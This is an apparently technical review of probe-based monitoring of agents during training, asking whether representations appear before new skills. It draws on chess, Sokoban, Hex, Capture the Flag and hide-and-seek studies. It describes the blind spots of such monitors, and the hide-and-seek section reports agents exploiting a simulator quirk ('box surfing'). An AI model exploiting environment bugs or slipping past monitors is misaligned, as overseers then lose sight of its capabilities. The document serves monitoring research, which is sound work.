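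A probe can decode information that a model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies two-layer models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' performance. Performance did collapse when a single attention connection to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked. A monitor based on nesting depth would therefore have tracked something the models did not need.

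*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in one type of image network that counts objects, the parts from which a probe can decode the count are not always the parts that affect the answer. It tested for effects by patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's processing of another. In the middle layers, patching the parts that represent the objects flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

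*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) makes the same comparison during training, using six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It covers four types of task at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They scored at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards, while the largest model's own answers started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the answers worse in four of the other five, and chance alone would produce about two effects large enough to detect.

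Xun concludes that these results strongly support using probes for early warning, because the information is there long before the behaviour. But a probe that scores 0.99 at every checkpoint can't indicate when the behaviour is about to appear. Probes can also score highly even on untrained transformers, and the study has no checkpoint from step 0, so its probes may have been reading something in the prompts that the models did not have to learn.

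The failed edits are weak evidence that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, the largest model usually favoured the right answer, so it must have been using relevant information somewhere, even though the edit had no effect. It may have used a different direction from the one the probe found. For the two largest models, measurement noise was also larger than the biggest effect in the study. An edit that does change behaviour in the expected way is good evidence that the model uses the information.

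Even a successful edit can be hard to interpret. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns that editing may push a network into states it never reaches in normal play, where its later layers produce nonsense. Concepts also constrain one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check.

### Training without the concept

Another way to measure how much an agent uses a concept is to train a second network that never encounters the concept and see how much worse it performs. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with the neural network that evaluates positions in the chess engine Stockfish 15.1. They trained one regular network and six restricted ones, deleting every position that contained a particular concept from each restricted network's training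 data. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

The network that had never seen a position where only one side had a queen lost 31.6 Elo points, scoring 45.5 per cent against the regular network. When the missing concept was the advantage of having a pair of bishops, the loss was 21.7 points. It was 11.7 for a pair of rooks, 10.0 for a pair of knights and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. For having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be useless, the loss was 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

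Probes for the bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. For the less important concepts, probes worked about as well on the network trained without the concept as on the regular one, so a probe can succeed on a concept that was absent from training.

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted three types of probe on one million positions and correlated the results with the Elo losses:

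| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Accuracy minus that on the restricted network | Accuracy minus that on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

They recommend neural probes and, where retraining is possible, comparison with a restricted network. The comparison has better support, because it improved the correlation for all three types of probe. The differences between the types mean very little, because with only six concepts a correlation of 0.69 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.96.

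Pálsson and Björnsson report that subtracting the untrained baseline did not help. A monitoring team still has reason to use the baseline, because it tests whether training produced the score, not how much the concept matters for play. For the ramp team, the equivalent of a restricted network would be an agent trained in worlds where the ramps are fixed to the ground, which would require another training run.

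### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Their autoencoder compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and rebuilt it almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White still had a queen. But as training went on, a linear probe's accuracy at detecting the queen from those numbers peaked and then fell, while its accuracy on the rebuilt position rose or stayed at 100 per cent. A neural probe on the narrow layer tracked the information more faithfully. Someone monitoring training with only linear probes would have concluded that the network was losing the concept when it was getting better at preserving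 it.

Sparse probes can also miss part of a concept that a network spreads over many units. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives the hypothetical example of a network that marks a capturable queen at whichever square the queen occupies. The sparsity penalty may leave the probe with weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, so it misses the rest. In the paper's results, concepts involving pawns were disproportionately hard to predict, possibly because the board has so many pawns. The ramp team could face the same problem if its network tracks walls separately for each part of the agent's view.

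More flexible probes can recover some of this information, but they need much more data. Pálsson and Björnsson's neural probe had a million positions. Lomasov and colleagues tried one on a much smaller set, and it reached only 57 to 67 per cent on standard chess, compared with 77 to 86 per cent for the sparse linear method. Flexible probes also bring back the risk that they learn the concept from their own training instead of reading it from the agent. It makes sense to run a neural probe alongside the linear one and to look more closely if only the neural probe's accuracy rises while its control accuracy stays flat.

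### Change from the run's own baseline

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that there is no clear threshold between 0 and 1 above which a probe's score shows that a concept is present. An r² of 0.6 might come from a network that represents the concept fully but in a form the probe partly misses, or from one that represents only something correlated with the concept. The paper suggests, as an intuition, that a sharp jump in the score is better evidence than a high score.

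A monitor can therefore compare each probe with its own earlier scores. If s_t is the score at checkpoint t, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over an earlier stretch of the same run, the change is

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m}{d}$$

Suppose the probe for "this ramp would reach the top of that wall" averages 0.30 between checkpoints 20 and 40, with a standard deviation of 0.03, then scores 0.45 at checkpoint 90, a rise of five standard deviations. A probe for "there is a wall ahead" that scores 0.95 throughout shows no change, despite its much higher score. Subtracting the earlier average cancels any fixed amount that the probe itself adds to the score, as long as the team keeps the scenes and the fitting procedure the same.

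The results depend on which earlier stretch of training is used as the baseline. Many AlphaZero concepts began to rise around step 32,000, so a baseline taken entirely before then would have led to most of them being flagged together. The timing was similar in a second AlphaZero training run, which suggests that a team could use a previous run to learn when such a general rise is normal. That may work less well in open-ended training, where the tasks can differ from one run to the next.

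If a probe already scores near its maximum on the untrained network, the team needs a narrower concept on which a probe of that network scores poorly. If the original concept was whether a ramp is nearby, the narrower one could be whether the ramp is tall enough for the wall behind it.

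## Whether representations came before behaviour in game-playing agents

In AlphaZero, concepts became decodable at about the same time as play changed. Three other studies tracked both probe results and behaviour during an agent's training, in the puzzle game Sokoban, the board game Hex and the team video game Capture the Flag. None of the three tested early warning, and only the Hex study directly compared when probe results and behaviour began to improve.

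### A Sokoban agent that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban over 250 million transitions (single steps in the environment). In their version of the game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent has no built-in search procedure. Its network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid.

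The researchers probed for two concepts. A square's approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and its push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never. Over the whole board, the decoded values trace the route the agent will walk and the routes along which it will push the boxes.

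Each probe uses only the 32 activations at one square, so it has 160 weights in total, 32 for each value. Most squares have the value "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1. For a single class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct and R is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes. If 90 per cent of squares are "never", a probe that always answers "never" is 90 per cent accurate but has a macro F1 of only about 0.19. On the finished agent, the probes did far better than probes of the raw board.

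To test whether the agent uses these representations, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short path, which it normally takes, or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved 98.8 per cent of the levels by the long path, compared with 27.8 per cent when the weights came from random probes. In 200 similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the edit worked in 80.6 per cent of levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random probes. Editing the first layer worked less well for boxes, with 56.2 per cent success compared with 31.5 per cent for random probes. The random probes' results for paths varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points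 on the third layer, so at least one of the five must have worked fairly often.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later, and the agent normally solves none of them. It solved some of them after the researchers inserted part of the right plan. Together, these results are good evidence that the finished agent acts on the plans that the probes decode, but they don't show when in training it began to do so.

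### Planning during Sokoban training

To find when planning began, Bush and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from standing still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks to think. An agent that plans can use this time to improve its plan, but one that only reacts to the board should gain little. In a set of corridor levels, the fully trained agent could solve at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra time, but it needed three steps of standing still to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors.

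The researchers saved a checkpoint after every million transitions for the first 50 million. At each one, they fitted new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps than without them. The probes' F1 scores and the number of extra levels solved rose together and were strongly correlated. Curves in the paper's appendix show that the representations formed mostly early in training, although their F1 scores at 50 million transitions were still somewhat below the finished agent's.

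The representation and the behaviour therefore appeared at roughly the same time. Bush and colleagues go slightly further and infer that the agent benefits reliably from thinking time only once the representations are sufficiently formed. That might mean the representations came slightly earlier, but the plot behind this inference shows one measure against the other and has no time axis. Two measures that rise during training can be strongly correlated even if one rises well before the other. For example, two measures might each follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve and take 20 checkpoints to go from 12 to 88 per cent of their final level. If one reaches its midpoint at checkpoint 15 and the other at checkpoint 20, their correlation over 50 checkpoints is about 0.98.

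Showing that representations came before behaviour would require setting a fixed criterion for each measure and comparing when each measure met its criterion. The checkpoints are close enough together for this, at intervals of 0.4 per cent of the training run, compared with 0.5 per cent in the ramp example.

### Labels taken from the agent's later moves

The Sokoban probes have a more basic limitation as a warning system. They cannot be fitted to a skill the agent has never shown, because a square's label depends on what the agent does later in the episode. Suppose the ramp team probes for the direction in which the agent will next push a ramp. If the agent at checkpoint 20 never pushes ramps, every label is "never" and the probe has nothing to distinguish. The first useful labels come from the agent's first pushes, which the team could have found in a behaviour log.

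The ramp team may be able to partly avoid this problem by fitting a push-direction probe on loose cubes, which the agent pushes often, and applying it to ramps in a scene where the agent has to stand still. If the probe then showed a route for the ramp, the team would have a sign of the skill before seeing the agent use it. Bush and colleagues could decode sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes, and in levels with the agent removed, although it had trained on neither. But the ramp probe would work only if the network represented pushing a ramp much as it represents pushing a cube, and the Sokoban results don't test that.

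The labels also make a rising F1 harder to interpret. Early in training, an agent moves almost at random, and no probe can predict random moves well. As the agent becomes more consistent, its future moves become easier to predict, perhaps even from the raw board. Some of the rise might therefore come from steadier behaviour, which would also help explain why the probes and the behaviour improved together. Fitting a raw-board probe to each checkpoint's data would show how much of the rise comes from steadier behaviour.

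### In Hex, behaviour improved first

Lovering and colleagues wrote a behavioural test for each of the nine Hex patterns they probed for. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells. In its test, the opponent takes one of those cells, and the agent must take the other to keep the connection. Each pattern had 100 test boards. For seven of the patterns, the researchers arranged the boards so that an agent would lose if it failed to use the pattern. The other two patterns mark cells that are pointless to fill, and the agent passes if it does not fill them.

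The threat of losing matters because the agent earns the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. On boards that left it other ways to win, it passed the test less often, although it may have recognised the pattern. Such a test can date a skill too late, which makes a probe appear to detect the skill before the agent can use it, even when it doesn't. The finished agent also made pointless moves in a quarter of the tests for cells that can no longer affect the result, presumably because wasting a move in a won game doesn't reduce its reward.

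To compare timing, the researchers found the first checkpoint at which each score was 5 per cent above its starting value. Behaviour scores began to improve about halfway through training, before probe scores did, and both levelled off near the end. The exceptions were ladder patterns, which occur along the edges of the board and were easy for probes to detect anyway.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that tree search discovers a pattern first and the network absorbs it afterwards. AlphaZero's training objective makes this plausible. Training minimises

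$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, p is the network's list of move probabilities, π is the list that the search produces and θ is the network's parameters. The middle term pulls p towards π. In the bridge test, the search can try the saving reply, reach a finished game and get the result from the rules. It can then favour that reply even if the network gave it a probability of only 2 per cent. The agent passes the test, and later updates raise the network's own probability. In line with this, the search began to pass the tests before the network could pass them alone.

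The search procedure is the same program at every checkpoint, so when its results improved halfway through training, something in the network must have changed. The search is limited to 64 nodes on a board of 81 cells, so it can barely try every reply once and depends on the network to guide which moves it examines. Some internal change therefore came before the behaviour, but the concept probes did not detect it.

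The scores that the agent gave to possible moves contain a hint of this change. For the correct move a, the researchers calculated

$$Z_a = \frac{\ell_a - \bar{\ell}}{s}$$

where ℓ_a is the score of that move, and ℓ̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the correct move has a Z of 1.5 and another move has a Z of 2, the agent will tend to choose the other move and fail the test, although it already rates the correct one well above average. The share of boards on which Z was greater than 1 began to rise before the pass rate did. For the bridge, this developed into reliable use of the pattern about 60 per cent of the way through training.

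Lovering and colleagues call this early information "pre-conceptual". They tested one explanation, that the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, by comparing its first-layer weights for different cells. They found that its knowledge of neighbours also started to improve about halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests.

Move scores are easy to record, and in this case they gave an earlier sign than the probes did. The ramp team could track the probability that its agent gives to pushing a ramp towards a wall in a fixed set of scenes. Someone would still have to think of the skill first and know which action counts as correct.

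It is uncertain how far the Hex probes trailed behaviour. The study had 20 checkpoints, so if they are evenly spaced, each interval is 5 per cent of training, which in the ramp run would be 500 million steps, or 12 hours. The 5 per cent rule may also make behaviour seem to come earlier. Suppose a pass rate climbs from 10 to 100 per cent while a probe's accuracy climbs from 80 to 95 per cent. A gain of five percentage points is one-eighteenth of the behaviour's total rise but a third of the probe's, so if both started to rise at the same time, the behaviour would probably reach the threshold first. Probe accuracy also rose at about the same time as the agent's overall playing strength, so the order depends on which behaviour a team chooses to date.

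### When search, memory or extra ticks do the work

A probe uses the activations from one part of an agent at one moment, but the agent's behaviour can depend on information held elsewhere or on a computation that has not finished.

In Hex, much of the agent's computation occurs when the search runs the network on later positions, but the probes used only the network's activations for the current position. To detect a pattern that the agent finds through search, a team may have to probe the network on the positions the search visits, or record how much of the search goes to each move.

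Probes may also miss information that an agent keeps in a separate memory. The Capture the Flag agent has a recurrent network and a separate memory that it can write to and retrieve from. On new indoor maps, once it had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances. The location of an entrance might therefore stay in the separate memory until the agent needs it. The researchers' probes used the recurrent network's activations, so they could have missed the location until the agent retrieved it. A team watching a similar agent should probe the contents of the memory too.

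In Sokoban, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks of computation. Probing the first tick would have decoded a less accurate plan and might have detected planning later in training. Bush and colleagues probed the last tick before each move, which is a sensible rule for other agents that compute for several ticks before acting.

Small transformers that answer directly can show the opposite order. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes could extract the correct output on all eight tasks before the models could produce it.

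### Knowledge and tactics in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, players score by carrying the opposing team's flag back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together in games with two players on each side. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or 2 billion steps, on a large set of generated maps. The system matched agents with others of similar skill and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Of the three studies, this one is closest to open-ended training, although the game itself never changed.

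The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 concepts. They fitted linear probes on 4.5 million game situations at several points in training. The agent's own base became decodable first, followed by the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Knowledge about tagging and about the teammate came later.

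To track behaviour, the researchers cut games into two-second clips and described each clip by 56 yes-or-no features at every step. They compressed the clips with a neural network and sorted the results into 32 clusters, some of which were recognisable tactics. Early in training, the agent began waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

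Jaderberg and colleagues plot knowledge and behaviour over the same period but do not test whether one preceded the other. One pair of results suggests that knowledge came first. By 45,000 games, the network's activations encoded whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Following a flag-carrying teammate, which depends on knowing this, became prominent only around the middle of training. If the middle was at 225,000 games, the gap is 180,000 games, or about 800 million steps.

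This is the best, though weak, hint of an early representation in the three studies. The researchers report when following was common, not when it first appeared, so the agent may already have been following its teammate occasionally at 45,000 games. The game also shows the status of the flags on screen, so the agent may have needed to learn little more than how to read the display. Even if the representation did come first, knowing that a teammate has the flag is useful for many tactics, so nobody could have predicted from an alarm at 45,000 games that the agent would start following its teammate, or that it would later stop.

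The same concept shows how much the choice of measure can change the date of detection. The researchers looked for single neurons whose activity, compared with a fixed threshold, predicted the concept with more than 97 per cent accuracy. They found one that was active only when the teammate held the flag. It appeared at around 200,000 games, 155,000 games after the information was present across many neurons. A monitor that looked only at single neurons would have detected the concept about a third of the training run later. DeepMind also describes a neuron that activates when the opponents take the agent's own flag.

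The behaviour clusters would also have been hard to use during training. The researchers pooled recordings from all the agents they analysed and defined the clusters afterwards. A team watching a live run would have no recordings of a tactic that had not yet appeared, and so no cluster for it.

Changes in the agents' rewards may also have been a clue to new behaviour. Each agent had its own rewards for 13 kinds of game event, and the training system adjusted them to help the agent win. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Home defence became more common as that penalty grew. Teams that let a program adjust an agent's rewards or tasks could log those changes with almost no extra work.

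### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

All three agents started from random weights, whereas SIMA 2 started from a pretrained model. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a robot-control model before and after reinforcement learning, using linear probes that predict whether an episode will succeed. Its results suggest that training may strengthen or weaken activity along task-related directions, depending on the part of the network. If so, a probe could decode a concept equally well throughout training while the concept's influence on behaviour grew. A monitoring team could check for this by plotting both the probe's accuracy and the average size of the activations along its direction.

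A probe of this kind may predict during an episode that the robot is about to fail, but this doesn't show whether further training will produce a new skill.

In the preliminary run in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reinforcement learning barely moved the activations, while distillation (training one model on another's outputs) moved them much further, with average cosine similarities to the original of 0.79 to 0.96. The researchers measured all this on a single set of prompts, so larger changes remain possible on other prompts. Probing scenes close to the tasks the agent is currently practising would reduce the risk of missing such changes.

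Concepts can also become harder to decode with more training. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, probes for the current subgoal did worse, on average over ten runs, once the model had trained for more than 100,000 steps. The model was learning to predict recorded behaviour, before any reinforcement learning. If the same happens in agents, a team with widely spaced checkpoints could miss the period when a concept is easiest to detect.

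### The three agents compared

| Study | Checkpoint spacing | Order found | Could the probes have given a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Every 1 million transitions for the first 50 million of 250 million | Roughly coincided; a lead or lag of a few checkpoints is possible | Perhaps of planning in general, but not of a specific skill the agent had never shown |
| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | 20 checkpoints, or about 5 per cent of training each if evenly spaced | Probes trailed behaviour; scores for the correct move rose before the pass rate | No, though the move scores might have |
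| Jaderberg and colleagues, Capture the Flag | Reported points include 45,000, 200,000 and 450,000 games | Not tested; one concept was decodable well before a related tactic became common | Possibly, but without identifying the tactic |

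## Choosing concepts when the skill is unplanned

Every probe in the Sokoban, Hex and Capture the Flag studies tested for something the researchers had already thought of. This suggests a serious objection to using probes to detect unplanned skills. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples without first specifying a concept, which nobody has done for a skill that nobody planned. If this is right, probes can warn a team only about skills the team already expects.

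### How far the objection holds

Linear probes do need labels, although some other ways of monitoring a network don't.

Labels require a concept, but the concept doesn't have to describe the skill. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) identifies where 22 Atari games store variables such as character positions and the current room in their 128 bytes of memory, so a program can label every frame automatically. Choosing these variables did not require guessing what an agent would learn to do with them.

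Developers can sometimes write a concept for an unplanned skill in advance, because they may expect an agent to pick up a skill they aren't training it for. The objection assumes they can't, and this assumption is its weakest part. The objection applies fully only to skills that nobody imagined, so its importance depends on how common those are.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which inspired the ramp example, describes a hard case. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earn 1 point per step if they are all hidden and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The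 seekers get the opposite rewards, and neither team is rewarded for using objects.

The hiders first learned to run away, and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

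Baker and colleagues had thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" exploited a quirk of the simulator. Agents can apply a force to themselves even when they are off the ground, and if an agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this change to 458 million games.

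| Strategy | Games played | A relevant concept | A list that would have contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | An opponent can see me | Any list based on the rules, since rewards depend on who can see whom |
| Fort building | 25 million | Boxes and walls close off every way in | An expert's list |
| Ramp use | 100 million | A ramp is touching a fort | Probably an expert's list, or a list of relations between objects |
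| Ramp defence | 110 million | A ramp is locked and far from the fort | A list built from the simulator's record of positions and locks |
| Box surfing | 380 million | An agent is moving the box it is standing on | Only a very long list of combined relations |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Every box is locked | A list built from the simulator's record of locks |

This table is much easier to fill in now than it would have been in 2019. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team, but it names only hiding, chasing and building forts as ones the team predicted. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. A list written beforehand would therefore probably have covered two to four of the six.

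Box surfing is also difficult to put on a list because it depends on a fact about the simulator, that an agent can move a box while standing on it. This is true in every game, so every example would have the same label and a probe would have nothing to distinguish. The researchers could have built some boxes that agents can't ride, but only if they had already noticed the quirk.

The hiders also surprised Baker and colleagues in a variant of the game where they had to protect 50 pellets of food. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, but the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. A list of concepts based on the researchers' prediction would have included "boxes surround the food" and might well have left out "boxes surround a seeker". A program that generated concepts by applying "surround" to every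 kind of object and player would have produced both.

### Probing for ingredients

A team can best answer the objection by probing for the ingredients of skills instead of the finished skills. These ingredients can include where objects are, whether they can be moved, where things will be a few seconds from now, what another agent can see, and what it intends to do. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), a linear decoder could predict other agents' goals from an agent's hidden layers, in a task where the agents had to spread out over different spots. Even a skill that nobody has imagined will probably use ingredients like these, and there are far fewer ingredients than possible skills.

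Agents learn ingredients for many purposes, so an ingredient can be present long before a given skill appears, or even if the skill never does. OpenAI's agents receive the position and velocity of every object in view as part of their input. A probe for the position of a visible ramp would therefore work before training starts, about 100 million games before the seekers use ramps.

Objects out of view are a better test because the agent has to remember them. Baker and colleagues showed agents six boxes that each moved left or right and disappeared behind a wall. For agents from each of the six phases, they then froze the network and trained a small classifier, or probe, on the agent's memory to predict how many boxes had gone left. Agents from the first phase, before any tool use, did best, and later agents lost much of this ability. A monitor that raised an alert only when this score rose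 would have missed every use of tools.

The researchers also gave agents from each phase further training on new tasks. Agents from the first phase learned to arrange boxes about as well as later agents did, although they had never built a fort. On a task that involved locking a box and returning to the starting point, performance improved with each phase, by 20 per cent from first to last. This improvement accompanied the new strategies, but nobody could have used it to predict which strategy was coming.

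In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) provide evidence that an ingredient and a skill do not always occur together. They trained seven versions of a hider under different conditions against a seeker that followed fixed rules. The hider saw only images from its own viewpoint. They used linear probes to test whether the hider's network encoded its visibility to the seeker.

One hider moved more slowly than the seeker and escaped in only 1 per cent of games. A probe on its network was still 81.1 per cent accurate, compared with 68.9 per cent on an untrained network. Another hider could accelerate and got an extra reward for staying out of sight. It escaped in 33 per cent of games, but the probe on its network was only 63.2 per cent accurate, barely better than the 60.0 per cent on an untrained network. The slow hider may have encoded that it was visible but been unable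 to get away, while the fast one could often survive by outrunning the seeker.

Across all seven hiders, the correlation between escape rate and probe accuracy is about −0.48. With so few hiders, this is consistent with no relationship, and it does not support the idea that a better-encoded ingredient means a stronger skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that moderate disadvantages lead to the best representations, because the agent has to make up for its weakness. They probed only one set of features in each finished network, so the fast hider might have encoded its visibility elsewhere.

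A broad ingredient, such as "there is a ramp nearby", gives little warning of a skill. A narrower one, such as "this ramp would reach the top of that wall", gives more, but choosing it takes more foresight, because anyone who thinks of it has nearly thought of the skill.

Concepts about the future partly avoid this trade-off. "Where will this object be in 50 steps?" can be asked about any object without specifying a skill. But as with the Sokoban probes, the labels depend on what the agent does. If the agent never moves a ramp, the label is always the ramp's current position.

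### Ways of drawing up the list

*Domain experts* can name concepts that no program would produce, such as "this fort has a gap", and explain what a change in each one would mean. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a list of this kind for the cooking game Overcooked, with predefined intentions such as picking up an onion from the onion pile. If a partner found a new way to use the kitchen, none of these intentions would describe it.

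An expert is likely to have the same blind spots as the developers. OpenAI proposed five tests of capabilities it believed hide-and-seek agents might eventually acquire: counting hidden objects, returning to a starting point, locking boxes in order, placing boxes on target sites and building a shelter. These are sensible tests, but none requires an agent to ride a box, which the agents learned to do.

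The environment's own variables provide exact labels that are easy to collect, and a team can use them without guessing what the agent will learn. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a small version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game with one box and one ramp. Its state consists of the positions and velocities of the agents, box and ramp, whether the box and ramp are locked, and the current time step. A team probing for ramp use could start from almost the same list.

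These variables leave out relations, such as whether the ramp is touching a wall, so the team has to construct them. A program could generate more complex concepts by combining basic relations, as Stooke and colleagues did to form XLand's goals, but the number of combinations grows quickly. 200 basic relations give 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. Box surfing involves roughly three relations: the agent is on a box, the agent is holding that box, and the box is near a fort. At one or two seconds per fit, probing only the pairs in 10 layers would take 55 to 110 hours for each checkpoint, and many scores would jump by chance.

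Someone has to decide which variables and relations matter. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier lists of state variables because people had to design them by hand for each environment and nobody had shown that the probe results were related to reinforcement learning performance. Probing for listed variables may also fail in worlds that a neural network generates as images, because there may be no record of where the objects are.

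*Hazard analysis* starts with an outcome the team wants to avoid and works backwards. If the outcome is an agent getting past a wall, the agent could go through, around or over it. Going over requires height, which the agent could gain from a ramp, a box or another agent. This leads to concepts such as "I am higher than this wall" and "I am moving towards the wall while standing on something". Both would have been relevant to box surfing in the hide-and-seek arena, and the team could have chosen them without knowing how an agent could ride a box.

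This method works best when there are few bad outcomes and many ways to reach them, but it produces nothing for an outcome that nobody has considered. A team asking how seekers might reach the food would have had no obvious reason to ask how hiders might imprison the seekers. The method can also miss a route that relies on a simulator bug, unless one of its concepts is general enough to cover that route.

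*Language models* can propose hundreds of concepts in minutes. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) names people and language models as the two usual sources of concept lists. A model may suggest something a small team would overlook, but it draws on what people have already written, which is unlikely to cover a quirk in a new simulator. The team also has to turn each suggestion into a function that labels frames correctly. Hide-and-seek would be a poor test of this method today, because a current model's training data probably includes descriptions of box surfing.

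A long list also creates a problem of selection. Raman and colleagues' own concepts come from state variables, which they divide into 44 true-or-false concepts for the grid game MiniGrid and 228 for Pong. Their algorithm picks a smaller set that separates situations in which actions have different consequences. It measures the difference between situations s and s′ as

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

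where Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. The method is meant for building agents that act on a few understandable concepts, and there it works well. Selecting a quarter of the concepts, it beat three simpler methods in four of five environments when the concept values were exact.

The same method could discard the concepts a team most needs for early warning. For example, two scenes might differ only in whether a ramp is tall enough to get over a wall. An agent that never climbs ramps can expect the same reward in both, so D is 0 and the algorithm can drop the concept. It also can't choose a concept that is missing from the original list. A team might instead keep the whole list, run the algorithm at every checkpoint and note when a concept first becomes relevant to the agent's decisions. Raman and colleagues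 did not test this use.

*Earlier or smaller runs* show which skills agents have learned and provide recordings for fitting probes. In OpenAI's simplified arena, which has fixed interior walls and one ramp, agents still went through running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. A team that ran this version first would have had good reason to add ramp concepts to its list.

Agents in a smaller run may never reach the later skills. OpenAI's standard hide-and-seek setup took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach ramp defence, and 380 million games to reach box surfing. Runs that used a quarter or an eighth of the standard amount of data in each update never reached ramp defence. The number of stages also depended on the environment. Agents went through six stages with random walls, four without walls, and only two without walls when the team size was also fixed at one. A full-sized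 earlier run would be much more informative, as long as its tasks were similar.

For the ramp run, a sensible list of 40 concepts would begin with relations from the simulator and concepts from a hazard analysis, then add experts' suggestions and any skills seen in smaller runs. Language models could help find gaps in the list. Two lists that each cover half of the important skills would together cover 75 per cent if their omissions were independent, but in practice they will tend to miss the same skills and so cover less. OpenAI's researchers did not expect box surfing, for example, and a run that ended at ramp defence would not have revealed it either.

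### How many skills would trigger an alarm

A team's chance of getting an alarm for a new skill depends on both its list and its probes. If C is the share of important skills that the list covers and d is the share of those that the probes detect, then the share that triggers any alarm is

$$A = C \times d$$

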